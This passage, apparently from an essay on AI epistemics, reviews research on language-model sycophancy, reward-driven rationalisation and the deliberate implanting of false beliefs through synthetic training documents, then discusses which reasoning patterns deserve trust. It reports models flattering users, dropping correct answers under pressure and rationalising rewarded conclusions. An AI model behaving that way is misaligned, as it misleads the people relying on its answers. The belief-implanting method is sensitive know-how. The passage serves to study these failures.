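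Measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on what the user says. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models for verdicts on moral stories. They then added either a user's contrary opinion or a challenge that didn't favour any verdict, and compared the results with a version that had neither. In one comparison, a fairly confident opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often, but a mild challenge raised the rate by only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect was 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the challenge. Across ten of the models, how much a model yielded to opinions was almost unrelated to how much it yielded to challenges.

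Changing an answer can also be the right response. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, one model reworked a problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A simple count of changed answers doesn't distinguish the two. Developers who trained models to change their answers as rarely as possible would discourage honest correction along with flattery. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a similar danger. Pulipaka and colleagues found no sign of it in their tests, where every model revised its view whenever the evidence called for it.

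It is also unclear whether approval is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three small model families, using three benchmarks. Training on human preferences increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining on text and further training on example answers. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.6% after pretraining to 79.6% after the example answers and 81.8% after preference training. It then rose to 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

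These results count against the simple explanation that models flatter us because we reward them for it. A model could learn to flatter by imitation, since people often agree with one another in writing and developers may choose agreeable replies as examples. But Yang and colleagues' models had at most eight billion parameters, and their preference training didn't use live thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI may therefore be right about its own update, though it changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment.

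Howe and Carroll (2025) also found, in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, that reward training can lead a model to generate plausible rationalisations of rewarded conclusions. If so, a fluent argument for an answer is weak evidence that the answer came from good reasoning. The learned theologian's arguments raise the same problem, because he may have found them only after he had his belief.

### False beliefs that survive scrutiny

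In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would discover its own errors if it thought hard enough or faced good objections. They deliberately trained false facts into models, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For that one, they generated tens of thousands of documents that assumed it was true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained a model to predict them along with ordinary web pages. They did the same for two dozen facts, some far more plausible than others.

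The models applied the false facts as well as repeating them. For example, when Slocum and colleagues asked for smart oven code, the cake model tended to use the wrong temperature. The researchers also asked questions that depended on the false fact only indirectly, such as how much bakeries should budget for oven maintenance.

They then told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue with them over four turns. Most of the false beliefs survived all of these challenges, and the models often argued back, citing supporting details from the documents. Making a model think longer before answering didn't consistently help. In one case, a model noted that people commonly recommend 350°F but still settled on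 450°F.

False facts that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule to solve physics problems, but could identify the rule as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Slocum and colleagues could also distinguish most of the false facts from true ones by how a model represented them internally, but not the most plausible false facts.

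How firmly a model holds a belief also depends on how it acquired the belief. When Slocum and colleagues only put a false fact in the instructions, the model used it but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way of training models to accept facts given in their instructions. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but in long arguments models still gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs learned from training on documents.

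The cake model was trained only to predict documents and wasn't rewarded for the false temperature being useful or agreeable, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to beliefs that arise from reward. But it gives us reason to doubt that reflection would remove them, because a model has to check a belief using whatever else it has learned. The gravity belief was fragile because it conflicted with a great deal of physics, while the cake belief came with hundreds of supporting details. Lewis's fortune-teller had the same problem when she consulted her crystal ball about crystal-gazing. Thinking longer about cakes doesn't add the kind of observation that baking one at 450°F would provide.

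### Which patterns deserve endorsement?

Suppose a clinic wants a model to answer patients' questions and has to decide which of the model's inference patterns to trust. It could trust the patterns that earned reward, those that stay accurate across many kinds of task, or only those that meet both criteria.

Reward alone is a poor guide to which patterns to trust because it depends on what the scorer checks. A new penalty for errors can make a guess that used to raise the expected score lower it instead, even though the evidence for the answer is the same. If reward were the only test, a pattern might therefore stop deserving trust just because the marking changed. The GPT-4o update also passed this kind of test, since users liked it.

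Accuracy across varied tasks is a better test. Damani and colleagues tested a plain reward for right answers. Someone who looked only at accuracy on HotpotQA would have thought it a great success and missed the harm it did to calibration on other tasks. Few errors are harmless everywhere, so varied tasks do roughly what varied ticket prices did for Alice.

This test has limits too. If sailors who fear gulls wrote the answer keys for every task, a superstitious model would pass. Similarly, the guarantees for meta-induction held only relative to the available forecasters. The clinic needs at least some tasks whose answers come from observed outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered. Accuracy also doesn't determine what is worth saying. A model that accurately reported the number of letters in each patient's question would be useless, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that an accurate reply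 can ignore what a frightened person has just said.

Requiring both tests would exclude flattery as inaccurate and letter-counting as useless, but it would also exclude good patterns when the reward is badly designed. A model that admits ignorance when it has no idea gets no credit on nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, while guessing would have earned it some. If the clinic used those benchmarks as its test of reward, it would have to reject the model's honesty.

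The clinic would do better to use the two tests for different purposes. It could use accuracy across varied tasks to determine which ways of drawing conclusions the model may use, and reward to determine which questions the model works on, how much effort it puts in and how it phrases the results. The clinic could reward a kind tone as much as it liked, as long as this didn't change what the model told patients about their chances. Reward might still affect how the model draws conclusions, as the thumbs-up clicks may have, so the clinic would have to keep testing accuracy after every change to the reward.

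### Shortcuts for systems with limited resources

Demanding accuracy may be unfair to systems that lack the resources for it. Every real system has limited time, memory and computing power. A surveyor measuring a garden treats the earth as flat, and allowing for its curvature would waste an afternoon. It seems right for her to use an inaccurate shortcut, and for a program to do the same.

Some errors are unavoidable for a system of a given design. Kalai and colleagues discuss trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" if the pronoun came earlier in the sentence. When the two cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Other errors can be avoided with more computation. Kalai and colleagues found that one model repeatedly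 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out first could count them reliably. No feasible amount of computing, however, would let a model decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key.

A shortcut can be better than a more accurate method when a right answer is worth little. Suppose a quick method is right 90% of the time and uses 0.01 units of computing, while a thorough one is right 99% of the time and uses 0.20. If a right answer is worth 1 unit, the quick method brings an average of 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 and the thorough one 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. If a right answer is worth 10 units, the quick method brings 8.99 and the thorough one 9.70. The quick method is better for any answer worth less than about 2.1 units, so a system that always used the thorough method would waste computing on trivial questions.

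Defenders of accuracy can accept all of this. A system that uses the quick method can give its answers a credence of 0.9, which is accurate, and switch to the thorough method when more is at stake. If it had learned to treat the quick method as infallible, it would have no reason to switch. The surveyor likewise doesn't believe that the earth is flat, and she would use a different method to plan a flight to Australia.

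Knowing that a rule is a shortcut also helps when conditions change. "Lead is heavier than feathers" is a good rule for someone loading a cart, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is whether a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers. Kalai and colleagues mention that some models may get questions like this wrong because they are unlike the training text. A system that tracks where its rule has worked might notice that this question is different.

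Keeping track of reliability also uses resources, which weakens this reply. A system that estimated the reliability of every shortcut, and then the reliability of that estimate, would be in the position of Hume's clerk. But it doesn't need to go that far. One average success rate for each shortcut takes little memory, and Damani and colleagues' model learned to report its confidence with hardly any loss of accuracy.

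Some shortcuts seem to help because they distort estimates. The noisy programs that gained from confirmation bias chose better because it exaggerated the difference between their estimates of two options. A designer who could change how such a program chooses could keep the estimates accurate and make it pick the option with the higher estimate more consistently. If she couldn't change that, the bias might be the best the program could do, though its estimates would still be poor forecasts.

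Some systems are too simple to represent uncertainty. A smoke alarm responds to smoke from burnt toast just as it does to smoke from a burning sofa. It is right to build alarms that way, because missing a fire is far worse than raising a false alarm. But its owners can know how often it goes off when there is no fire, and check the kitchen before they call the fire brigade.
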